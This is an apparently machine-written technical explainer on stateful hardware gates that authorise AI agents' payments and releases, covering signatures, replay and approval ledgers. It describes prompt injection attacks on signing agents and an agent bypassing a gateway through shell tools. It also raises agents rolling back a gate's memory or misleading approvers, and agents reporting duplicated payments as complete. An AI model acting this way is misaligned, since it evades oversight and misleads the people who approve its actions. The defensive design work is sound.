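# Stateful Hardware Gates on the Actions of AI Agents

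## What a hardware gate does, and why it needs a memory

A stateful hardware gate is a device that authorises an AI agent's actions one at a time. The agent can request a payment, a software release or a deletion, but the request has no effect until the device signs it. The device also keeps a record of what it has signed and what its owner has since withdrawn or changed, and it refuses requests that the record rules out. The design applies an old idea from computer security, a small trusted component through which every request must pass, to the newer practice of letting AI systems spend money and change software by themselves.

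An *agent* here is an AI system that chooses actions and requests them through software tools. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give refunds, reservations of scarce stock, new cloud servers and money transfers as examples. These are *consequential actions*, meaning they have a lasting effect outside the agent. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, points out that a company can filter a chatbot's text before anyone reads it, but a transfer or a deletion is often permanent the moment it runs. Agents also make hundreds of tool calls a minute, and a person who has to approve each one soon stops reading them.

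The *gate* is the component outside the agent that must authorise such an action before it takes effect. The *sink* is the system that carries out the action, such as a bank's ledger or a code repository, and it must check the gate's authorisation and reject any request without it. If the agent also holds a password that the bank will accept instead, the gate protects nothing. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) built a gate and a stand-in for the sink in software on a single machine, then tried 10,000 times to bypass the gate and call the tools directly. The stand-in rejected every attempt. However, Fatmi also reports that, overall, about 0.07 per cent of attempts in normal running executed without a valid authorisation, and attributes this to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests. The two results are hard to reconcile, since a malformed request should not have executed at all.

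### Signatures, and the devices that make them

The gate's authorisation is a digital signature. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, sets out how one works. The signer has two long numbers, a private key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them. Software condenses the message into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and the signing algorithm combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits this exact message and came from the holder of the private key. If someone changes 500 to 5,000 after signing, the check fails. The bank needs only the public key to check a signature, and that key can't be used to forge one.

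All of this depends on the private key staying secret, and secrets near an agent tend to leak. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how agents mostly log in to services with access tokens and keys that work for anyone who holds them. In one 2025 incident, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using the AI tools already installed there to search for them.

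A hardware security module (HSM) is a physical device, usually a plug-in card or a box on the network, that protects keys and does the cryptographic computing itself. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a much smaller chip found in most personal computers, and a secure element is its counterpart in phones and bank cards. They differ in price, speed and how hard they are to break open, but all use a signing key in the same way: the device receives a message and returns a signature, while the private key stays inside. The device will sign whatever the software in front of it submits. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) stresses that this includes requests planted by hostile text.

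A gate's cryptography can fail as well as its hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so the owner of a gate that signs with RSA or elliptic curves, the methods in NIST's 2023 standard, cannot yet tell whether the gate is affected. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. A gate built now should sign with one of those, or at least let its owner change the signature scheme without replacing the device.

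### One payment, two approvals

An *approval* is a recorded decision, by a person or a trusted service, to allow a particular action. A *token* is a message that carries an approval to the gate, and several tokens can carry the same approval. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. On Monday a manager records approval A, for a payment of 500 dollars to a supplier's account. On Tuesday the supplier lowers the price and changes banks, and the manager records approval B, which replaces A and allows a payment of 450 dollars to the new account.

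Suppose a gate has a signing key but no memory, and it signs any payment that matches a genuine approval. Let *r* be the request with the approval attached, and let *d* = *f*(*r*) be the gate's decision. On Monday *f*(*r*<sub>A</sub>) is "sign", which is correct. But *f* depends on *r* alone, so the gate will sign every time anyone submits *r*<sub>A</sub>. If the bank's confirmation is lost and the agent asks again, the supplier receives 1,000 dollars instead of 500. Tuesday's change doesn't affect the decision either, because B did not exist when the manager approved A and nothing in *r*<sub>A</sub> refers to it. If *r*<sub>A</sub> is submitted after B, the gate will sign it, and the company will pay 450 dollars to the new account and 500 to the old one.

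Stricter rules about the request do not fix this. A limit on the amount, a list of permitted accounts and a check of the manager's signature are all sensible, but A passes all of them the second time, just as it did the first. An expiry time helps somewhat, because the gate then checks a clock, but until A expires the gate will sign it as often as the agent asks, and B may well arrive before then.

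The gate lacks a stored state *s*. With one, the decision becomes *d* = *f*(*r*, *s*), and each decision or new instruction also changes *s*. Once the gate has signed A, the state marks A as *consumed*, meaning that its permitted number of uses is used up. If the manager withdraws A before anyone uses it, A is *revoked*. When B, a later approval for the same purpose, arrives and replaces A, A is *superseded*. The gate refuses an approval that has any of these marks. Using an approval more often than it allows is *replay*, whether with the old token or a new one that carries the same approval.

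The gate has to update *s* in the same step as it makes its decision. Peng and Wu show why with two agents on a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Each agent asks to transfer 1 credit, each check finds 9 spent, both transfers go through, and the team has spent 11. The figure was correct when each check read it but out of date by the time the money moved. Two copies of A that reached the gate at the same instant would both get through in the same way if the gate updated *s* in a later step.

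In the experiments in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 of 10,152 runs (39.8 per cent), and in 58 per cent of the runs where an acknowledgement had gone missing. A comparison system that tracked only tokens rejected every reused token, but issued a new one each time the agent applied again. The case of A after B has been measured less, but it can arise in ordinary use. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a message that sits in a queue while its recipient's details change or someone withdraws the approval.

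The sink could keep the record. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a design that appends each admitted effect to a history in the same atomic step as the sink's own change. The sink is a good place for the record when it supports this. But a company cannot redesign its bank, and a bank that was never told about approval B has no reason to refuse A.

### Always invoked, tamper-proof, small enough to verify

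Security engineers judge such a component by a standard from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Anderson proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. He set three requirements for it.

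The monitor must always be invoked. For an agent's gate, this condition is called *mediation* and means that every path to the effect passes through the gate. The monitor must also be tamper-proof, since otherwise whoever alters it decides what it permits. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two conditions hold. Anderson judged a Honeywell computer of the day by this standard. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check during most of the operating system's work on the user's behalf. The operating system did not meet the standard as a monitor either, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine fully, and attackers in trial exercises had repeatedly broken it.

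A hardware gate is attractive because a separate device with one task has some chance of meeting all these requirements. Adding memory makes them harder to meet. Anderson's monitor consulted a table with users along one side, files and programs along the other, and entries such as "read" or "write". The table records who may do what, but it has no entry for "once" or "until something replaces it". A gate that stores such facts has more code to verify. It also gives an attacker a new target, because someone who restores the memory to its Monday morning state (a *rollback*) makes A payable again without touching the key.

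### Other safeguards, and the Therac-25

Several other protections for AI systems are easy to confuse with a gate. One is training models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusal then depends on the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 language models against eight attacks drawn from real incidents. The fully evaluated models refused between 38 and 100 per cent of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused half. With a software gateway on a separate host, none of the attacks succeeded. This result covers calls that passed through the gateway and that its policy forbade, so it reflects the design of the test as well as the quality of the gateway.

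A filter model reads requests or outputs and estimates whether they are harmful. A payment under A looks equally harmless both times, so a filter could catch the second only if someone supplied it with the history. A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network connections, but an agent that pays suppliers needs a connection to the bank, and a sandbox that allows that connection allows both payments. A switch that stops the computer, whether on the wall or built into an AI chip, halts good and bad work together and cannot recall money that has already been sent. A gate allows or refuses each action individually, before it takes effect. It can also *fail closed*, meaning it refuses when information is missing or a component breaks.

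The best-known argument for putting the check outside the software that runs the machine, rather than just writing that software more carefully, comes from radiotherapy. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled accelerator that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that physically prevent an unsafe setting. The manufacturer left much of this protection out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion.

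The Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to the deaths in Tyler, Texas. Its hardware interlocks worked, no patient was harmed, and nobody noticed the error until after the accidents on the Therac-25. Repairs to the Therac-25 included a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse, whatever the software commands. Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should keep hardware interlocks when they add computer control.

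The parallel with agents has limits. The Therac-25's software was faulty, but nobody was deliberately directing it to harm patients. Its shutdown circuit also had an easier task than a payment gate, because a sensor can measure radiation and the safe limit doesn't change from day to day. No sensor can distinguish the first payment under A from the second. Leveson also warns in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Agent gates can have the same weakness. In Ganesan's design, which nobody has yet fully built, secure hardware holds the keys, but a background program on the host checks each request against its permissions. Whoever takes over that program can obtain genuine signatures without extracting a key.

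### Mistaken, manipulated or opposed

How much a gate must withstand depends on the agent it controls. A *mistaken* agent makes errors but does not try to defeat the gate. It might request A again because a reply was lost, or try to pay A on Wednesday because its copy of the instructions predates B. A gate with an accurate memory stops both errors, and physical protection against tampering adds little.

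A *manipulated* agent acts on instructions that someone has hidden in the text it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which a malicious entry in a public issue tracker led an agent to read private code repositories and publish their contents. In the running example, an attacker might write in an invoice that A never arrived and that the agent should pay again. The gate still refuses, because A is consumed. It offers much less protection if the hidden text leads the agent to request something that the user's own permissions allow. Kodathala concedes this for aiAuthZ, where only limits such as those on amounts and recipients still apply.

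The hardest case is an agent that works against the gate of its own accord. It might look for another route to the bank, try to roll back the gate's memory, or mislead the manager into approving the wrong thing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The incident is evidence that models can break into a real company's systems, which is reason enough for a designer to prepare, but it is not evidence that the models set out to defeat a safeguard. Anderson complained that the controls of the day were meant to contain accidents and errors, and failed when a user with legitimate access, which an agent also has, attacked them on purpose.

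All three have a problem with mediation, though. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools of two agent systems switched on alongside the gateway, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

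## Tying a signature to one exact action

The agent can get the wrong payment signed by requesting it, because the device signs whatever arrives through a valid session. This is true even if every path to the bank passes through the gate and nobody can extract the private key from the chip.

### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Its compiler, which turned customers' source code into programs the machine could run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did,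 so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

The compiler, which nobody had broken into or altered, had the company's permission to write its statistics and should have used the customer's permission to write the output. But a request to open a file did not record which permission applied. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that combines a file's name with the right to use it. If customers must supply a capability for the output file, they cannot misuse the billing file, because they have no capability for it.

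A signing device that an agent can call is in the same position as the compiler. The company authorizes it to pay, but it takes requests from an agent that reads invoices, emails and web pages written by strangers. Sambrook and Sovio point out that a planted request reaches the device through the same session as a genuine one and looks no different.

### Hardware with and without checks

Sambrook and Sovio also measured how much protection comes from the hardware and how much from the checks in front of it. Their system, which they published in August 2026, signs documents and software changes rather than payments. A request passes through five layers:

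1. The agent and the keystore (the component that holds the keys) register with each other in advance, so an unknown program cannot open a session.
2. Each turn of the conversation gets its own session. An encrypted credential carries the user's exact words, the tools the agent may use, a maximum number of signatures and an expiry time, and the agent cannot change any of these.
3. Fixed rules, with no language model involved, check the tool, the remaining quota and the document. They also check whether the agent has fetched anything from outside.
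4. A second language model judges whether the request matches what the user asked for.
5. The hardware signs.

Most of the protection comes from the check on the document. Before the agent reads anything, the operator registers the hash of the document to be signed, using a command that is not among the agent's tools. If the agent later submits anything else, the hashes differ and the software refuses within a millisecond. This works when the document already exists, for example a reviewed correction to a program that the agent only has to apply. If the operator asks the agent to find the fault and write the correction, there is nothing to hash yet, so a person has to approve the result.

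For the main experiment, Sambrook and Sovio chose three models that tend to follow planted instructions, and also told them to obey every instruction so that the models' caution would not hide the effect of the checks. The planted text asked the agent to sign a different file from the one the user wanted, to sign an extra file before starting, or to read out a private key. The attacks succeeded in 18.1 per cent of 144 trials with the checks off, and in none of another 144 with all five layers of checks on.

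The 18.1 per cent figure combines two conditions. In 108 trials the agent used the hardware interface with the checks switched off, and the attacker got a signature in 18 of them. In the other 36 trials the key was in an ordinary file, and the agent disclosed the key in 8. The rate for hardware without the checks is therefore 16.7 per cent, the more useful figure for a company that plans to buy a signing device and connect an agent to it. The "hardware" in these trials was a software emulator of an HSM, although the same code passed its functional tests on a real TPM.

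The baseline measures how models behave, and it varied a good deal. Qwen2.5-72B signed the wrong file in 11 of 24 trials and never leaked the key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed the wrong file once in 24 trials but leaked the key in 6 of 12. A fourth model ignored almost every planted instruction, and Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the total. The zero result across 144 trials mainly confirms that the code works as designed, because the software refuses a document with the wrong hash whatever the model does, and an agent cannot read out a key file that does not exist. The checks did not get in the way of legitimate work, as the models completed all 20 of the ordinary tasks that they attempted.

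An attacker can also plant instructions in the descriptions that tell an agent what each of its tools does. Whoever runs a tool writes its description, so a compromised supplier can change it. In tests with a public collection of these poisoned descriptions, the three models followed the attacker in 37 to 48 per cent of trials. When Sambrook and Sovio rewrote the attacks to target signing, the success rate fell to between 3 and 9 per cent. They then wrote three attacks of their own, which succeeded in 9 of 9 trials with one model, 8 of 9 with another and none with Qwen. With the hash registered in advance, none succeeded with any model. The check compares documents, so it makes no difference how the attacker's instruction reached the agent.

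The evidence is weaker where the operator cannot name the document beforehand, as when someone tells an agent to go through an inbox and sign whatever needs signing. In that setting, the poisoned descriptions succeeded in 87 per cent of trials with one model and in all 30 with another. The rate fell to zero when the system required human approval for every such request, but no person took part. The requests timed out, which the system counts as a refusal. In the matching test with legitimate requests, the test program approved them automatically. The experiment therefore shows that the requests reach the approver, but not whether a person would have spotted the bad ones.

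The model-based filter in the fourth layer failed against an attacker who chose a plausible file name. The filter receives the name of the tool, the key, the file name, the file's size and the start of its hash. It does not receive the document's text, because hidden instructions there might sway it. When the user asked for a signature on contract.txt and the attacker substituted a file called appendix_b.txt, the attacks succeeded in 90 per cent of trials without the filter and in none with it. Sambrook and Sovio then renamed the substitute contract_v2_final_approved.txt. The filter blocked nothing in 60 trials, and the attacks succeeded about as often as they did without it. They report this as a central finding and keep the filter only because it spares the approver some of the more obviously bad requests.

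In this design, the hardware holds nothing relevant to the decision except the key. The quotas are in a database on the host computer, and the registered hash is in a program on the same machine. Someone who took control of the host could register a different hash or reset the quota, and the device would sign. Sambrook and Sovio exclude a compromised operating system from their threat model. That is reasonable for a study of planted text, but it is a large limitation for a gate. They also warn against letting ordinary developer tools use the same key, because signatures requested by those tools bypass the first four layers.

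### What the hash has to cover

Sambrook and Sovio suggest the same method for payments, where the operator commits to the amount and the recipient before the agent reads the invoice. The designer has to choose which facts about a payment to include in the hash, whereas a document leaves little to decide because it is a single block of bytes.

Take approval A, for 500 dollars. Suppose the gate computes

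*h* = *H*(payee, account, amount, purpose, approval number)

and signs *h*. The bank computes the same hash from the payment it is about to make, and pays only if the signature fits. With a sound hash function nobody can find two sets of fields that give the same *h*, so changing any field makes the check fail. A field that is missing from the list gets no such protection. Two payments that differ only in the missing field have the same *h*, and a signature for one is a signature for both.

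If the signed data omits the amount, a signature for a 500-dollar payment will also authorize one for 50,000. The data must also include the currency, since 500 Kuwaiti dinars are worth about three times as much as 500 dollars. If it omits the account, the signature covers only the payee's name, and anyone who can edit the company's address book can redirect the money after the manager has approved the payment.

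The hash should include the payee's name as well as the account number. Banks route money by number, but managers recognise names. If the hash leaves the name out, software can show the manager the supplier's name above a stranger's account number, and the signature will still be valid. If the name is included, a bank that compares names with account holders may notice the mismatch.

The purpose identifies the debt, for example by an invoice number. Without it, a signature for one invoice could be used to pay another for the same amount. The gate also couldn't connect Tuesday's approval B with the debt that A was meant to pay, so it would have no reason to refuse A. The approval number distinguishes payments that are otherwise identical. If the company pays the same supplier 500 dollars for cleaning every month, the March and April payments may share a payee, account, amount and purpose.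 Without the approval number, they would also share a hash, and a gate that records what it has signed would have to either refuse April's payment or allow March's to be made twice.

These fields may not be enough if a company has accounts at two banks. Unless the signature also covers the bank's identity, both banks could accept it. In Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, every signature covers the identity of the service that will receive it. The software that runs the agent takes this identity from the live network connection, so a manipulated model cannot substitute another.

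The gate and the bank must also turn the fields into bytes in the same way. If the software just joins the fields together, an amount of 500 followed by account 04417 gives 50004417, and so does an amount of 5000 followed by account 4417. The hashes are identical, so a signature for the smaller payment will also authorise the larger one to a different account. Designers avoid this by fixing the order of the fields and marking where each begins and ends, which they call a canonical form. Yubico, which makes YubiKey security keys, held a programming contest in 2026. Its account of the contest, *Code and connections*, describes two entries that hashed a payee, an amount, an action and a one-time number in this way.

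A gate that makes decisions about a payment needs to receive the payment's fields and compute the hash itself. If software on the host computes *h* and sends only that, the gate can still sign it but cannot recover the amount or the account from it. The gate therefore cannot apply a spending limit or notice that the account is new.

The disadvantage of a long list is that somebody has to know every field in advance. Sambrook and Sovio ran into this problem with software changes. Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, identifies each change partly by the change before it and by the time, neither of which is known until the agent makes the change. Their system therefore signs only the files and the accompanying message, so the signature would also be valid for the same files and message at another point in the project's history. That may be harmless in most projects, but a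 company that releases software should decide deliberately whether to accept it.

When nobody can know a field's value in advance, an approval can set limits on it instead. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a signed mandate that names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, such as a range of amounts or a list of recipients. A software proxy checks each call against the mandate. The signature covers every action within the limits, and Racioppi accepts that a call can meet all of them and still be a bad idea. The system is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no measurements.

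### What the approver can read

A complete hash ties the signature to a payment, but that payment may not be the one the manager meant to approve. Managers cannot read hashes, so they rely on a description that software shows on a screen. If an attacker controls that software, the manager can read "500 dollars to the supplier" and approve a different payment. *Blind signing* is the usual term for authorising a transaction without seeing its full details in readable form.

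In February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Bybit required several people to approve large transfers using hardware devices. The devices and signatures were genuine and nobody had stolen the keys, but the approvers thought they were approving a routine transfer between the exchange's own accounts. Requiring more approvers does not help if they all rely on the same false description and none checks the real transaction on an independent screen.

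The usual remedy is a *trusted display*, a screen that the signing device itself controls. The device decodes the message it is about to sign and shows the result, so an attacker who controls the manager's computer cannot make the screen show one action while the device signs another. Spirkovski's *Ledger Launches Mobile App for Enterprise Clients* describes a system from Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency. The approver reads the transaction on a handheld device that has its own encrypted channel to the HSM holding the master key. A phone only relays messages between the two, and Ledger says the system remains secure even if someone takes over the phone.

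A trusted display works well for payments, because a payee, an account and an amount fit on a small screen and a careful person can check them in a few seconds. It is much less useful for a software release, where the change may run to thousands of lines. The device can show the hash of the release, but a person who approves it is still signing blind unless they have read the code elsewhere and compared the displayed hash with one they computed from that code on a machine they trust.

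The manager also can't tell from an accurate display whether the information is true. When the supplier changes banks on Tuesday, the screen can show the new account number exactly as the bank will receive it, but the manager has to check that the account belongs to the supplier some other way, such as by calling a number already on file.

The approver also has to trust the device itself. The Paypers' *Ledger launches Atom secure phone after wallet tampering* (2026) reports that attackers bought genuine Ledger wallets, fitted them with hidden implants designed to capture passwords, and resold them through resellers in Southeast Asia. The article cites an estimate of more than 90 million dollars in losses. Ledger said that its own systems and devices were not compromised, but that would not protect a customer holding an altered wallet. A company that gives its managers approval devices should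 buy them directly from the maker and have a way to check them on arrival.

All of this depends on the manager reading the screen. Security researchers call the habit of approving without reading *approval fatigue*, and an attacker can encourage it by triggering more requests. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype does not limit how many requests reach the approver, though they plan to add a cap. The registered hash is their better answer because the manager decides once, before the agent has read anything hostile, and requests that match the hash need no further approval.

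Other designers require a person's approval only for a short list of risky actions. In an article written with Yubico, Kaul of IBM suggests transfers above a set amount, payments to new counterparties and releases of code to critical systems. Such lists need careful wording. Tuesday's change in the running example is a new account number for an old supplier, which is a classic sign of fraud. A rule about large sums and new counterparties would let it through without approval, because the amount is smaller and the supplier isn't new.

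It may also help to show the approver why an action needs confirmation. Racioppi's design shows the requested action next to the clause of the mandate that calls for confirmation. Racioppi intends to measure how long people take to respond and how often they give up. Ganesan also says that user studies are needed to test whether people review such prompts carefully. The designers agree that careful review is a weak point, but none of them has yet tested it with people.

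### What current designs bind, show and remember

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator ties each signature to the most context: the service, a one-time challenge from that service, the action, a counter that goes up with every signature, and the hash of a mandate that a named person has signed. For an action on the mandate's high-risk list, the approver receives a summary on their own device and signs a hash of all this data with a passkey, the hardware-backed login key found in most modern phones. The approval is therefore valid for only one request. The summary is the weakest part of the design because a background program on the agent's host writes it and an ordinary phone displays it, so the approver depends on both to describe the action correctly.

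The counter is meant to reveal a copied key. If two devices use the same key, their counts will eventually conflict, and the service can revoke the credential. The counter does not record what the agent has done, so it does not block a second request for the same payment, which gets the next number. The background program also keeps a log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, and every signature carries the latest hash so that services can detect later alterations. But the design uses the log as evidence and does not check it before signing.

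Ledger relies more on the device's screen. In its Agent Intent system, the agent queues a proposed transaction, and the owner reviews it on a Ledger device and confirms it by hand. Ledger warns that these tools are in early development. The signature covers the transaction itself, and according to Ledger's *Signing transactions and messages*, the device first shows the type of operation and the network. In *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), Ledger argues that phones and laptops are unfit for approving important transactions because browsers, messaging apps and malware run on the same machine. Ledger has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the alternative, but the Bybit theft supports it.

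The same article describes an older Ledger product for companies that comes closer to a gate. People use Ledger devices to set a policy inside an HSM, for instance that three of five named officers must approve and that one must be the chief financial officer. The policy can also depend on the amount, the recipient and the time of day. The HSM signs only when the policy is satisfied, so both the key and the decision to sign are in hardware, unlike in Sambrook and Sovio's prototype or the Agent Authenticator. Ledger does not describe a record of which approvals a customer has already used or replaced.

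Yubico, IBM and the login provider Auth0 divide the work differently. IBM's software decides which of an agent's actions need a person's approval, and Auth0 sends the request to that person separately from the agent. IBM gives the example of a message asking someone to approve a $500,000 transfer to a named vendor. The person reads it and taps a YubiKey, a small security key that plugs into a computer or touches a phone. The tap is good evidence that someone with the key was present. IBM and Kaul both call the result proof that a specific person authorised the action, but that goes too far, because a YubiKey has no screen and the description appears on a phone or computer that an attacker might control.

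How closely an approval is tied to the payment depends on how the company configures the scheme. Auth0 requires a message of at most 64 characters with each request. An international account number can take up 34 of those, and the dollar sign is not allowed. The company can also include a longer, structured description. The request expires after five minutes at most. If the person agrees, Auth0 returns an access token to the application that asked. The bank, or whatever system acts as the sink, must then check that the payment matches the details the person approved, because the tap alone does not enforce this.

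A newer YubiKey feature ties a signature more tightly to one action. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* describes how a key with the 5.8 firmware can sign exactly the bytes it receives, with one touch for each signature. If those bytes are the hash of a complete payment, the signature covers only that payment. But software on the computer normally computes the hash, and the person who touches the key sees only what the computer shows, so they can't verify what they are signing. Yubico offers the feature for early testing and tells developers not to use it in production.

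| Design | What the signature covers | What the approver sees | What the device stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Authenticator (not yet built) | Service, challenge, action, counter and mandate | A summary on their own phone or computer | Keys; software on the host checks the mandate and keeps the log |
| Ledger Agent Intent | The transaction | Transaction details on the device's own screen | Keys; the queue of proposals is separate |
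| Yubico, Auth0 and IBM | The approver's presence and identity; the payment only if the company sets this up | A message on a phone or computer | Keys |
| YubiKey 5.8 signing preview | The exact bytes sent | Whatever the computer shows | A master key; it discards each signing key after use |

Suppose that on Wednesday the agent asks to make Monday's 500-dollar payment again. Under the Agent Authenticator, with payments on the high-risk list, the manager gets a second prompt with a new challenge and a higher count. With Ledger, a blockchain such as Ethereum would reject a second copy of Monday's signed transaction, because each transaction from an account carries a sequence number. But a new proposal gets a new number, and the device will display it accurately and wait for confirmation. A YubiKey will sign the same bytes each time someone touches it. With all three, if the agent makes a new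 request, the only safeguard against paying twice is the manager's memory of the first payment.

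## What "single use" has to mean

"Single use" can apply to the token, the approval or the outside effect, which here is the arrival of 500 dollars in the supplier's account. A system that limits only the token to one use can accurately be called single-use and still pay the supplier twice, so the manager would still have to remember Monday's payment.

### A second token for the same approval

On Monday the manager records A, and the service that issues tokens gives the agent a token, *z*<sub>1</sub>. The agent presents it, the gate signs, and the bank pays. Then the network loses the bank's reply. The agent can't distinguish this from a payment that never happened, so it asks for permission again. The issuer has marked *z*<sub>1</sub> as spent and would reject it, but the agent is making a new request for a payment that the manager did approve, so the issuer creates a second token, *z*<sub>2</sub>.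 The agent uses each token once, and the supplier receives two payments, 1,000 dollars in total.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* calls this failure semantic replay. It can happen without an attacker if a message is lost and the agent tries to finish its job.

A signed token cannot change, so writing the number of permitted uses into it does not enforce that limit. A token marked "one use" is still marked "one use" after someone has used it. In *AgentCap* (2026), the signed token therefore carries only the initial number of calls, and the gateway keeps its own record of how many remain.

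A stricter token has the same gap. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which a custodian holds the secret, such as a bank password, and the user signs a grant for one exact operation. The signature covers a random value that the custodian accepts only once and discards even if the attempt fails. The grant also states how many executions it allows, from one to unlimited. Nobody can redeem a one-use grant twice, but if the agent proposes the same payment again, the protocol starts over with a new random value and a new grant. A person who signs each grant gets a second prompt and may notice the repetition. The protocol also lets another agent sign, in which case there may be nobody to notice.

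### How CapLease counts uses of an approval

CapLease, the system that *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* introduces, keeps the count with the approval. It is software, and it takes over after an earlier check has decided that the action is allowed. It begins by computing an identity for the action:

σ = (*P*, *h*<sub>c</sub>, *h*<sub>a</sub>, *R*)

*P* is the user on whose authority the agent acts, *h*<sub>c</sub> is a hash of the operation (here, a bank transfer), *h*<sub>a</sub> is a hash of all its details, and *R* is the resource it affects. CapLease stores the agent's name, session and task outside σ, as limits on who may use the approval and where. If they were in σ, an agent that crashed and restarted in a new session would seem to be asking for a different payment.

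CapLease also needs a *confirmation event*, *e*, which records one occasion when the manager saw the action and agreed to it. Two monthly payments to the same cleaner can have the same σ, and only *e* tells them apart. The budget, *b*, is the number of times the manager allowed the action, which for A is 1. The approval is then the combination

α = (σ, *e*, *b*).

The ledger, a database of these approvals, accepts only one record for each pair of σ and *e*. When the agent asks again after the lost reply, the ledger returns Monday's record without issuing new budget. This rule prevents the second payment through *z*<sub>2</sub>, but only if *e* stays the same. If the approval service sends the manager the same question twice and logs two confirmation events, the ledger will treat them as two decisions and allow two payments.

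Each permitted use has its own slot in the ledger, which passes through three states:

1. *Issued.* The manager has approved the payment and nobody has started it. The manager can still revoke it.
2. *Prepared.* The ledger has checked the request against the record and moved the slot out of the issued state in one indivisible step. If two copies of the request arrive together, one takes the slot and the other finds it gone. The ledger also computes a key for this use, *k* = *H*(record number, slot number, tool).
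3. *Committed.* The bank has returned a receipt that contains *k*, and the ledger has checked it.

The ledger must save the prepared state permanently before anyone contacts the bank. Otherwise, a crash just after the payment would leave no record of it, and the restarted system would start the payment again. A hardware gate should likewise release its signature only after it has saved the change. A crash after the save leaves a prepared slot, which means the payment may or may not have gone through. To recover, the system sends the same request with the same *k* instead of opening another slot.

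Revocations go through the same ledger, so their order relative to other entries is always definite. If the manager revokes A before the slot is prepared, the payment cannot start. If the revocation comes later, the outcome depends on the bank. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2026) distinguishes services that check authority when they accept a request from services that check it when the effect happens. With the first kind, revoking authority after the request is accepted has no effect. A gate cannot guarantee the cancellation of a request that the bank has accepted unless the bank offers a way to cancel it.

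An agent can also hand the payment to a second agent. CapLease sets aside part of the original budget for the second agent, so the two cannot both spend that part.

### Three limits, and what each one needs

Let *N*<sub>issue</sub> be the number of slots that the ledger makes available for α, *N*<sub>admit</sub> the number that reach the prepared state, and *N*<sub>effect</sub> the number of payments that actually happen. CapLease aims for

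*N*<sub>effect</sub> ≤ *N*<sub>admit</sub> ≤ *N*<sub>issue</sub> ≤ *b*.

The limit on issuance comes from the rule of one record for each pair of σ and *e*. It holds only if equivalent requests get the same σ, one decision by the manager always gives the same *e*, the information about each tool is correct, and nobody can restore the ledger to an earlier state. The limit on admissions depends on all of these conditions and also requires the step from issued to prepared to be indivisible, even when several machines use the ledger at once.

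The ledger alone cannot enforce the limit on effects. Suppose the gate admits A once, sends the payment and receives no reply. If it resends the payment and the bank treats that as a new instruction, one admission produces two payments. If it does not resend the payment, the supplier may never be paid.

Asking the bank whether the payment arrived is not always enough to make a retry safe, as Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. After a timeout, the request may be lost for good, or it may be stuck somewhere and run after a delay δ. Until it runs, the bank reports no payment in either case. An agent that always completes the payment when the request is lost must resend it within some time *T*. If the bank's records lag by λ, and δ is longer than *T* + λ, the agent will also resend a request that is only stuck, and the payment will happen twice. Waiting helps only when the bank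 guarantees a maximum delay, and few services do.

Li's experiments covered 25,930 runs with nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. When only the acknowledgement was lost, the frontier models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs. When the request was still in transit, the same models duplicated it in 56 per cent. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74 per cent, and the agent could not have prevented the duplicate because it never saw an error. In 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so a manager who read only that report would have had no reason to look for one.

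### A sink that recognises a repeat

An operation is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same result as doing it once. Setting a price to 450 dollars is idempotent, but paying 450 dollars is not. A service can make payments safe to repeat by accepting an *idempotency key*, a unique value that the client sends with the first request and with every retry. The service stores the key, and if it receives the key again, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. CapLease uses *k* as its idempotency key.

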